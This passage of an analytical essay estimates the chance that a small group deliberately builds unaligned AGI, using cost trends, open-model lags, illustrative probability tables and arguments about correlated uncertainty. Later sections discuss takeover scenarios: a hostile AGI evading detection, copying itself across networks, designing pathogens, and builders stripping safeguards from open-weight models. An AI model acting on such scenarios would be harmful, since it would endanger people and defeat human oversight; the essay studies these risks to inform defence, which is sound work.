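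The rate of catching up is the right one for estimating N, because a small builder will nearly always be following someone else. But a follower who relies on distillation needs access to the stronger model, and the model's owner can try to prevent that.

The data also include only a few models at each level of ability, so a single unusual one can change the slope a great deal. According to the newsletter, some of these fitted lines imply improvements of 30,000 times a year. Developers may also tune newer models to the tests, so a newer model that scores the same as an older one may be worse at real work. Both problems are reasons to distrust the top of the range more than the bottom.

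The newsletter's other concern is that some inventions save a larger share of the computing in larger training runs. In one experiment, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in a very small run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If much of the measured progress comes from such inventions, someone who can only afford a small run will miss part of it.

Cheaper hardware adds to the savings. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. The next table applies this rate and the estimates above to an AGI that initially costs $1 billion to train.

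| Yearly gain from better software | Total yearly fall in cost | Years until a $1 billion run costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 4.8 |
| 6 times | 8 times | 3.2 |
| 10 times | 14 times | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 23 times | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 85 times | 1.6 |

The starting price is invented, and a trend this steep may not continue through a thousandfold fall. Even so, the estimates differ less on timing than they seem to, because a twentyfold difference in the yearly software gain changes the wait by only a factor of three.

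The price of using a finished model is falling too. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has dropped by 5 to 10 times a year. That figure includes the effects of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that *The Price of Progress* attributes a drop of only about 3 times a year to better algorithms.

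### How soon published models catch up

A builder who can start from a published AGI does not have to wait for training to become cheap, so how long he waits depends instead on how far open-weight models lag behind companies' private models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by about four months since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months.

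Open models may take longer than four months to reach the present frontier. The four-month figure measures how long ago closed models were at the open models' level, and is not a forecast of when open models will catch up. Open models were 8 points behind on the index, a gap Epoch compares with the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Copying might let developers of open models close the gap faster.

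The lag also varies with the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, as of October 2026, for finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, warns that such comparisons run every model in the same simple setup, without the specialised software that its developer trained it to use.

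Only people with the hardware to run a published model can use it. In August 2025, Epoch found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the true lag may be longer because developers often tune small models to particular tests, according to a copy of the finding on Longterm Wiki. The finding covers models of up to about 40 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz, or about 70 times as many. The best open models are therefore far too big for such a card.

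If these lags held for AGI, an open-weight version would appear about four months to a year after the first closed one, and people could run something equally good at home perhaps a year or somewhat more after the closed one. But these lags were measured on short tests. An AGI has to do long and varied work, and a small model that does well on exam questions may be much further behind on such work.

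### What keeps the number down

Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive, even as the cost of any given ability falls. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026*, a forum post from June 2025, puts the price of a frontier training system at $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024 and $7 billion to $11 billion in 2025. It counts only five companies that had computing power on that scale and were trying to build AGI. In Epoch's median scenario, spending on hardware for the largest training run triples every year and reaches $200 billion by 2030.

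These prices will keep the first AGI in very few hands, but the delay for other builders could be short. If AGI first required $200 billion of hardware, and that cost then fell at the rates in the table for software gains of 3 to 10 times a year, it would reach $1 billion within two to four years.

Chip ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from a few cloud companies. A newcomer who wanted to train an AGI from scratch would probably have to deal with one of the same suppliers.

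On the other hand, Epoch thinks that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so much of it is available for other purposes. The supply is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Governments can limit who gets these chips, but some chips get past these limits. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

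N would fall most if developers stopped publishing their best models. Some already withhold them. Meta published the parameters of Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models of its time, but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, did the same with Qwen3-Max. Moonshot and Zhipu were still publishing their best models in 2026. They may eventually stop in order to earn more money, since China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

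A ban on publishing would have to cover every developer who reaches AGI, because a single developer who published a model would make it available to others. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, and the developer who publishes need not sympathize with successionism. Pilz and colleagues also mention that a rival company, a government or a large terrorist group could steal a model that its owner never meant to release.

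### What would stop an attempt

The chance of success, s, applies only to capable actors who try, so leaving someone out of N for lack of money and also lowering s for that reason would count the same obstacle twice. Skill and money that are enough for a serious attempt may still not be enough to succeed.

There is almost no direct evidence about s, since nobody is known to have made a serious attempt. One can still break it into stages and ask how likely each is to go well:

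s = P(training works) × P(money lasts) × P(suppliers keep serving him) × P(nobody stops him).

Each probability is conditional on success in the earlier stages. The values below are invented to show how the two main routes might differ for a small group.

| What has to go right | Training from nothing | Altering a published AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The training works | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The money lasts | 0.5 | 0.95 |
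| Suppliers keep serving the group | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Nobody detects and stops it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **s** | **about 0.04** | **about 0.6** |

Large training runs are hard even for experts. Pilz and colleagues stress that access to computing power does not guarantee a powerful model, because spreading the work efficiently over many thousands of chips takes talented researchers. A failed run may leave no money for a second one. Altering a finished model is much easier, though a clumsy attempt could still damage the abilities that made it an AGI.

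Suppliers are mainly an obstacle for builders who need a lot of hardware. A cloud company could ask such a builder what he is doing and cancel his contract if it objected to the answer, but someone who already owns a few suitable machines doesn't need a supplier's approval. Large projects are also easier to detect, since a large data centre needs buildings, staff and a great deal of electricity, while a few servers look like any other office equipment.

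Secrecy makes every stage harder because a builder who hides his purpose cannot recruit openly, ask outside experts why his training keeps failing, or tell investors what they are paying for. Aum Shinrikyo's germ weapons failed despite the group's scientists and wealth. A successionist builder could avoid some of these problems by posing as an ordinary AI company, but the more people he employed, the more of them might notice his purpose.

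AI assistance could make up for some of the missing expertise. OpenAI's researchers seem to find it valuable, because Epoch estimates that their use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. But these researchers are among the most skilled in the field, so the figure does not show how much an assistant could help a weaker team. A commercial assistant might also refuse to help or report the request, while an open-weight one with its safeguards removed would do neither.

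In the invented example, assistance that raised the chance of successful training from 0.3 to 0.9 would triple s, to about 0.11, for someone training from scratch. Even perfect assistance could not raise s above 0.125 unless it also helped with money, suppliers or avoiding detection. Assistance would have a larger effect on N, because it would make the work possible for people who could never have attempted it otherwise. The same tools would also help anyone looking for hidden projects, so the chance of detection could rise.

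A reasonable range for s is 1 in 100 to 1 in 5 for a small group that trains an AGI from scratch, and 1 in 5 to 9 in 10 for one that alters a published AGI. Both ranges are judgements, and the second is higher mainly because that group has much less left to do.

### An illustrative projection

Suppose that 10 organisations can build AGI in the year it first becomes possible, and that their number then doubles every d years. After t years,

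N = 10 × 2^(t/d).

The model counts give a rough idea of d. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, doubling about every 17 months. The number above 10²⁶ FLOP doubles about every 10 months between 2025 and 2028. Falling requirements would make N grow faster than these counts, but N would also grow more slowly because the same firms tend to release several models each. One year is a plausible middle value for d, but the result is extremely sensitive to this choice.

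| Years after the first AGI | N if it doubles every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 57 | 320 | about 10,000 |
| 10 | 320 | about 10,000 | about 10 million |

The last figure is not believable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5.6 million open-source AI projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and hardly any of them can have a team that could build an AGI. Growth would slow as the supply of people with the skill and the hardware ran out, probably well before N reached a million.

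The smooth curve also assumes that everyone has to train an AGI from scratch. If a developer published one in the second year, N would rise within days to the number of people and groups able to run and alter that model, rather than going from 40 to 80 over the next twelve months. Nobody has published a count of these people and groups, but 1,000 is a reasonable guess if the model needs a large cluster of chips, and 100,000 or more if it needs a few servers an ordinary company could buy. Both numbers would keep growing as hardware got cheaper, and the developer could not take the model back.

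## Combining the inputs and testing the answer

Given N, m and s, the probability that someone deliberately builds unaligned AGI is 1 − (1 − ms)^N. The three cases below are invented, and each covers ten years.

| Who can build AGI | N | m | s | Expected attempts (Nm) | Expected builds (Nms) | Probability of at least one build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few dozen laboratories | 50 | 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 22 per cent |
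| Thousands of small groups | 10,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| A large part of the software profession | 1 million | 0.01 per cent | 10 per cent | 100 | 10 | over 99.9 per cent |

In the first case, ms is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so each laboratory has a 99.5 per cent chance of not producing a build. The chance that none of the 50 produces one is 0.995^50, or about 78 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 22 per cent. In the second case, ms is 0.0001, and the chance of no build is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. In the third, ms is 0.00001, and the chance of no build is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.005 per cent.

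The small number of laboratories keeps the first result low. About 60 per cent of the time none of them tries, so even if every attempt succeeded, the answer would rise only to about 40 per cent. In the second case somebody almost certainly tries, but nine attempts in ten fail. If s rose from 10 to 30 per cent, a build would be 95 per cent likely. The third result depends mainly on the number of actors. N is 20,000 times larger than in the first case, while m is a hundred times smaller and s is five times smaller.

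### How the cases compare with the evidence

The first case assumes far too many willing builders. Its m of 1 in 100 is ten times the top of the range estimated for individuals and small groups, and the value for a laboratory acting as an organisation is probably near the bottom of that range or below it. With an m of 1 in 1,000, the top of the range, the probability falls to 2.5 per cent. With the middle estimate of 1 in 30,000, it is less than 0.1 per cent.

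The second case is more plausible, though its value of m is at the top of the range. Its value of s fits a small group that trains an AGI from scratch, and if the number of capable actors started at 10 and doubled every year, it would reach 10,000 in about ten years. With the middle estimate of m instead, the probability is 3 per cent.

The third case combines an N and an s that belong to different routes to AGI. There would probably be a million capable actors only if someone had published an AGI that ran on ordinary hardware, and altering a published AGI should succeed at least one time in five. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, warns that multiplying capability, access and other factors together can hide differences between mechanisms, as it does here.

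Raising s to a more suitable 60 per cent would make a build even more likely. But m might be much lower than the case assumes, perhaps 1 in 10 million if most software engineers could build AGI. The expected number of builds would then be 0.06, and the probability of at least one would be 6 per cent. With the middle estimate of m, the expected number would be 20. So even with a million capable actors, a build could be unlikely or almost certain depending on m, which nobody has measured.

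### Doubt that more actors cannot remove

The formula multiplies together each actor's chance of failing, which is correct only if the actors are independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that every actor's ms is 1 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that it is zero for all of them. The average is 0.1 per cent, and for 3,000 actors the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one build. The true answer is 10 per cent, because 3,000 actors are practically certain to produce a build in the first case and cannot produce one in the second.

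| Capable actors | Formula applied to the average | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 300 | 26 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 3,000 | 95 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 30,000 | over 99.9 per cent | 10 per cent |

Adding actors raises the chance that at least one succeeds only to the extent that luck differs from one actor to the next. If something true for all of them makes success impossible, more actors won't change that, just as tossing a coin with tails on both sides a thousand times won't produce a head.

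This mistake is easy to miss because it barely matters for small groups. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of multi-agent AI systems, shows that for two components the error equals their covariance, a measure of how much their outcomes vary together. In the example above, the covariance is 9 in a million, so the formula is almost exactly right for two actors, but it is wrong by 85 percentage points for 3,000. Finding almost no correlation between any two builders would therefore not justify using the formula for thousands of them.

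A well-known example of the same error comes from the search for alien life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, imagine that the chance of intelligent life arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor takes its average value of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 inhabited ones, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they let the factors vary over their whole range, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time. The factors are the same for every star, so if a few of them are very small, all 100 billion stars may be uninhabited.

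The estimate of m has the same weakness. Suppose m is equally likely to be the low, middle or high value from earlier (1 in a million, 1 in 30,000 or 1 in 1,000), and s is 60 per cent because someone has published an AGI.

| Capable actors | If m is 1 in a million | If m is 1 in 30,000 | If m is 1 in 1,000 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6 per cent | 18 per cent | 99.8 per cent | 39 per cent |
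| 100,000 | 6 per cent | 86 per cent | over 99.9 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 1 million | 45 per cent | over 99.9 per cent | over 99.9 per cent | 82 per cent |

Averaging the three values of m first would give about 1 in 2,900, and the formula would then give 87 per cent for 10,000 actors instead of 39. The correct order is to apply the formula to each value of m and then average the results. Calculated this way, near-certainty requires about 3 million capable actors. The equal weights are arbitrary, and an even lower m would raise that number.

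Uncertainty about N works the same way. Biologists use "single-hit" models of infection, in which any one germ can start a disease. In one such model, *Impact of heterogeneity on infection probability* (2024) finds that a more variable dose is less likely to infect someone than a steadier dose with the same average. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer publishes an AGI, giving 91,000 people the means to build one. Otherwise, only 1,000 have the means. The average is 10,000, as in the second case. If ms is again 1 in 10,000, the probability of a build is 19 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in that case.

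A formula from research on patience gives a rough idea of how large the combined effect could be. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered how much a future reward is worth to someone who might lose it before it arrives. If the risk per year is known, the chance of still having the reward falls exponentially. If the risk is unknown, that chance is an average over the possible rates, each weighted by its probability. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the result for one spread of rates as 1/(1 + kt), where t is time and k is the average rate.

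If the expected number of builds in a decade is uncertain in this way and averages three, the chance of no build is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. The simple formula would give 5 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of at least one build would then require an average of 19 instead of three. Nobody knows whether the real uncertainty has this shape, but the assumption is not extreme, since the range for m alone spans a factor of a thousand.

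### Obstacles that would stop everyone

At least three facts would affect all successionist builders at once. One is whether AGI can ever become cheap to build. If it always takes a vast data centre, the thousands of small groups in the second case will never exist. Another is whether a single law or chip supplier could block every builder. The third is whether successionism ever leads people to act. If it mostly comforts them, many successionists may make no more attempts than a few would.

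Nuclear plant designers have long worried about shared obstacles of this kind, because a backup pump is useless if the same flood disables both pumps. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) divides such an event into a cause and a "coupling factor", the condition that lets the cause reach several components. If the only maker of suitable chips refused to sell them to unlicensed builders, the refusal would be the cause and the builders' dependence on that company the coupling factor. A builder who already owned enough chips would not depend on the company and could carry on.

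Engineers often summarise the problem with a single number, the "beta factor". *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from events which disable the whole group. A similar fraction can be used for builders. If 30 committed builders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96 per cent. Suppose instead that half of each builder's 90 per cent chance of failure comes from something that would stop them all. Each still has a 10 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 55 per cent.

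A law is more likely to stop everyone while there are few builders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that as AI spreads, more actors can do frontier development, which makes a coordinated pause harder. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought that control of computing power and other measures would make the worst outcomes less likely, but that a material risk would remain as models spread. Both points suggest that a shared barrier would work much better against people who train an AGI from scratch than against people who alter a published one.

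*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) also expects AI to spread to vastly more actors and become harder to police, but thinks this is unlikely to create a "vulnerable world", where a few people could devastate civilisation. If that is right, the reason probably lies in the technology or in society's defences, and it would apply to every builder. Disagreement about such a claim should make us less confident that someone is almost certain to build unaligned AGI, even if N is enormous.

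### Influences that make a build more likely

Builders can also affect one another in ways that raise the probability above what the formula gives. For example, if someone published reliable instructions for removing an AGI's restraints, s would rise for everyone who read them, and people who had lacked the skill would join the pool of capable actors. In the second case, instructions that doubled both N and s would raise the probability from 63 to 98 per cent.

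Copying a successful builder may increase the number of unaligned AGIs, but it doesn't change the probability that there is at least one. Imitation raises that probability only if people copy a failed attempt, or if the first builder's manifesto persuades others to try before he finishes. Publicity about a failure could encourage such attempts, particularly if it showed that the builder had come close.

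Forming organised groups can raise or lower the chance that someone succeeds. If 100 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of building unaligned AGI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. If they form five groups of 20, each group needs an 18 per cent chance of success to match that figure. Pooling money and skills might easily achieve that, since a group can hire an engineer whom none of its members could afford alone. If each group had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 97 per cent. But a large group is easier to notice, and a quarrel or an informer could end 20 people's efforts at once.

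These influences raise the inputs, while shared doubt lowers the answer even when the average inputs stay the same. If an estimate accounts for a possible recipe by raising the average value of s, it still has to allow for the chance that no recipe ever appears.

### Whether variation always makes things worse

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2018) introduced the survival model he later applied to superintelligence. He argues that any variation around the average annual chance of ending civilisation would shorten civilisation's life, so his survival times are a "best-case outcome". His example is someone who learns the necessary skills in order to end civilisation and is therefore certain to do so.

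The claim is true for fixed differences between independent people. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a more general result in 1956. According to *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009), he showed that when independent events have a given expected total, the number that happen is most spread out if all of them are equally likely. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) gives the same theorem in modern terms. For a given average chance of success, the probability that nobody succeeds is therefore highest when everyone has the same chance.

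When the uncertainty is shared, the claim fails. Two builders are enough to show this.

| How their chances of success are set | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Both have 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| One has 90 per cent and the other has 10 | 9 per cent |
| Each tosses his own coin for 90 or 10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| One coin toss gives both of them 90 or both of them 10 per cent | 41 per cent |

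The average chance is 50 per cent in every row. Known differences make it less likely that both fail, separate coin tosses make no difference, and a single toss for both makes it more likely. Sotos mentions assigning probability distributions to his inputs. Such a distribution can describe either how people differ or how little anyone knows about all of them, and his conclusion holds only if it describes how people differ.

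The distinction greatly affects his own results. He suggests that the model could explain why the universe looks empty. If a million individuals in each civilisation each have a one-in-a-billion annual chance of ending it, half of all civilisations are gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ lasts 56,000 years. But if in nine out of ten civilisations nobody would ever do it, and individuals in the tenth are ten times as dangerous, the average chance is still one in a billion, yet 90 per cent of civilisations last indefinitely. His figures are therefore not a best case if the uncertainty is about whole civilisations.

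Differences between builders raise the probability that someone will deliberately build unaligned AGI, though often only a little. The shared uncertainty about m usually matters more, so a claim of near-certainty based on average inputs is usually too strong. Reliable evidence that one particular person was both determined and well equipped would change that conclusion.

### What a failed attempt changes

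The formula also assumes that the hundredth attempt has the same chance of succeeding as the first. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) discuss the same formula in *Safety Cases*, a guide to how companies could show that their AI systems are safe to use. There, n is the number of systems a company runs, and p is each one's chance of causing a catastrophe. They call the formula naive, partly because a company that notices one system's failed attempt will watch the others more closely.

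They consider an extreme policy in which the company withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before any attempt is caught. If attempts are independent and come one after another, and people keep trying until one of these things happens, the probability is

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If each builder had a 10 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught would be 0.1/0.7, or 14 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent of attempts fail unnoticed and don't affect the result, because they neither end the series nor produce a build. The simple formula gives 96 per cent for 30 attempts.

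No government can stop every builder in the world the way a company can switch off its own systems. A milder response might still help a great deal. If the first builder had a 10 per cent chance of success, and each failure were discovered and halved the next builder's chance, the chance of at least one builder succeeding would never exceed 19 per cent, no matter how many people tried.

Learning offers much less protection when attempts are likely to work. For people altering a published AGI, the chance of success might be 60 per cent and the chance of being caught 30 per cent. Even if the first arrest ended all later attempts, someone would succeed before that arrest two times out of three. Nobody would have time to react, either, if several builders worked at the same time. Clymer and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI systems that misbehave simultaneously.

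The builders can also learn from failed attempts. Clymer and colleagues point out that an undetected failure may reveal how the defences work, which improves the chances of the next attempt. Aum Shinrikyo went on to make sarin after its botulinum toxin and anthrax failed. A failed attempt to train an AGI might be especially hard to recognise, because it could look like any other company's unsuccessful training run.

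Failures are also evidence about shared facts. In the earlier example, there was a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous case in which every actor had a 1 per cent chance of producing a build, and otherwise nobody had any chance. If 300 actors went through the period without a build, the probability of the dangerous case would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If the actors' chances in the dangerous case could have been much lower than 1 per cent, the same record would be weaker evidence against it.

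### Trusting a result above 99.9 per cent

A very high probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the point about very low ones. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, a reader should ask how likely it is that the report contains a serious mistake. With X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the probability is

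P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They note that doubt about the argument also pulls very high estimates down.

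Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident in the assumptions of the third case and thinks a build would be 30 per cent likely if those assumptions were wrong. The probability of a build is then 86 per cent, compared with over 99.9 per cent if the assumptions hold. The person would have to be about 93 per cent confident in the assumptions to call a build near-certain.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, the model and the calculation. They think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake is reasonable for a simple calculation, so even the arithmetic could hardly justify much more than 99.9 per cent confidence in the answer. The weakest part here is the model, which treats builders as independent and their chances as constant. The theory of probability is not in doubt, and anyone can check the sums.

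### Common errors

Anyone who uses or reads an estimate of this kind should look for the following mistakes.

- Leaving out the period. If 1,000 actors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of producing a build, the probability is 63 per cent over one year and over 99.9 per cent over ten.
- Applying a rate for the public to people who can build AGI, or the reverse.
- Counting opinions as attempts.
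- Counting one obstacle, such as lack of money, in both N and s.
- Combining inputs from different situations, such as the N for altering a published AGI with the s for training one from scratch.
- Averaging a shared unknown before using the formula. The calculation should be done for each possible value, and the answers averaged afterwards.
- Treating "above zero" as "near-certain". Any fixed chance above zero leads to certainty if the number of independent actors grows without limit, but no real population does. If ms is 1 in a million, even 10,000 actors have only a 1 per cent chance of producing a build.
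- Reading the probability of a build as the probability of a catastrophe.

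## Whether one hostile system would decide the outcome

A deliberately unaligned AGI causes a catastrophe only if it gets past everything that people and other AI systems put in its way. The probability that it does so at any time while it exists is q. "Catastrophe" also needs a threshold. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* sets one for the devastation of civilisation: the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

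If builds are independent attempts, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − msq)^N,

which is close to 1 − e^(−Nmsq) when each actor's chance is small. If ten successful builds are expected, so that Nms is 10, keeping the risk below 5 per cent requires a q of about 0.5 per cent or less. The defenders would have to stop 199 hostile systems out of every 200.

| Expected builds (Nms) | Largest q that keeps the risk below 5 per cent | Risk if q is 1 per cent | Risk if q is 10 per cent |
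|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 20 per cent | 0.25 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 1 | 5 per cent | 1 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 3 | 1.7 per cent | 3 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 10 | 0.5 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 100 | 0.05 per cent | 63 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |

Independence is as doubtful for attacks as it is for builds. If there is a 10 per cent chance that every hostile system has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise none has any chance, the risk with ten expected builds is 9.9 per cent, not the 39 per cent that the average q would give. Halving the number of builds would only reduce the risk to 9.2 per cent.

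One attempt could also affect whether another succeeds. Several hostile systems running at once might cooperate, and a method that worked for one altered copy of a published AGI would probably work for the others. But defenders who survive a first attack can prepare for the next. Yudkowsky, in his list of reasons for pessimism, expects the first serious failure to kill everyone, which would leave no defenders to prepare.

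If there are several lines of defence, none of them has to be nearly perfect to achieve a q of 0.5 per cent. Suppose a hostile system has to avoid detection, get enough computing power and then overcome its targets' security, and each obstacle stops it five times out of six. If the obstacles are independent, q is 1 in 216. But a system clever enough to avoid detection is probably also good at getting computing power, so the obstacles would tend to fail together.

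The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply this kind of reasoning to AI as a whole in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four layers that might save humanity: scientific barriers that keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban on developing it, AI goals compatible with human survival, and oversight that reliably detects and disables dangerous systems. Someone who deliberately builds an unaligned AI has already got past any ban and chosen not to give the system compatible goals. That leaves oversight and the possibility that the system is not very powerful. The philosophers warn that oversight must become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, and that its reliability has limits.

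### The case that one is enough

Bostrom compares two imaginary inventions, each of which would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. The first is a bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons. Its damage would be local, so most cities might well escape destruction, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. The second is a biological agent that kills billions of people after a single release. He thinks it would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

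A hostile AGI could cause damage of the second kind by designing a pathogen and getting someone to make and release it. It might also spread through computer networks, where defenders have to guard every way in because an attacker needs only one. If it could copy itself onto other machines, shutting down the original would not end the attack, and a surviving copy could try again years later. If ten systems each survived for ten years, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of success per year, the chance that at least one would succeed is nearly 10 per cent.

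Defenders also have to keep people alive, hospitals open and food moving while they fight. A hostile system has no such duties and can use methods that no government would. But it depends on electricity and working chips, which people supply. Unless robots could already do that work, a system that killed everyone in its first month would soon stop running. A builder who wanted a lasting successor would have to solve this problem, but one who only wanted people dead could ignore it.

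In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends when people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage or when nobody can make the weapon any more. If neither ever happens, the world is permanently vulnerable. He suggests that protective technology against nuclear weapons may be impossible. Without a defence, even a small yearly risk of attack would eventually lead to a catastrophe, unless governments became able to stop nearly every attempt in advance.

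The value of q could be close to 1 for the machines Yudkowsky has in mind, which are vastly more intelligent than people. An AGI that only matched skilled people would be more like a large, tireless organisation. A thousand copies could do the work of a thousand specialists, which is more than Aum Shinrikyo ever had. But governments and companies would have far more such workers.

### Defenders with better machines

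By the time a small successionist group can afford to build an AGI, other people will probably have stronger aligned systems and will have spent years using them to find and fix weaknesses. They will also control most of the computing power. If a hostile system ran on 0.01 per cent of the world's AI chips and defenders devoted only 1 per cent to security, the defenders would have a hundred times as much computing power.

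In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main protection against misuse has to lie "downstream" of the AI model, in the places an attacker is trying to reach. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect the recipient in either case. These defences matter a great deal when someone deliberately builds an unaligned system, because they stay in place even if the builder removes the model's restraints.

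Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI often helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders can search their own systems for flaws before attackers do and repair what they find. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to expose its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against biological attacks by screening purchases of materials and orders for genetic sequences, and AI could improve that screening.

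Part of their argument does not apply to a successionist. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. A builder who wanted a hostile system would not test it this way, and might give it all the access he had on the first day. The essay treats misalignment as a problem that arises without a malicious user, and misuse as a person exploiting a tool. Deliberately building an unaligned system involves both a malicious person and a system that acts for itself.

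In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might temporarily upset the balance between attack and defence. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders recovered, partly by using automated tools that anyone could download and that already found certain faults far better than any unaided person. But schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are still poorly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan add that attackers can use a new technology without waiting for a large organisation to adopt it, a wait that often slows defenders down.

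Some people take comfort from history. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies have seldom shifted the balance between offense and defense much. One piece of evidence is that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, calls this stability interesting but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. A weapon that makes attack easy can discourage war if both sides have it. Most of those who fought past wars wanted to survive them, so we can learn little from the record about attackers who do not care whether anyone survives.

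### Copying a hostile system's strategy

If influence always followed resources, having most of the resources would be enough to keep one hostile system from deciding the outcome. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) states this idea precisely. He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means things like money and computing power, which can serve almost any goal later.

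The assumption supports an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose that an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people with aligned AIs control the other 99 per cent. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. Every group can do whatever the AI does, so each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI. Together, people therefore keep about 99 per cent of the influence. On this reasoning, a hostile system built by a small group would gain a small share of the future and have little effect on the overall outcome.

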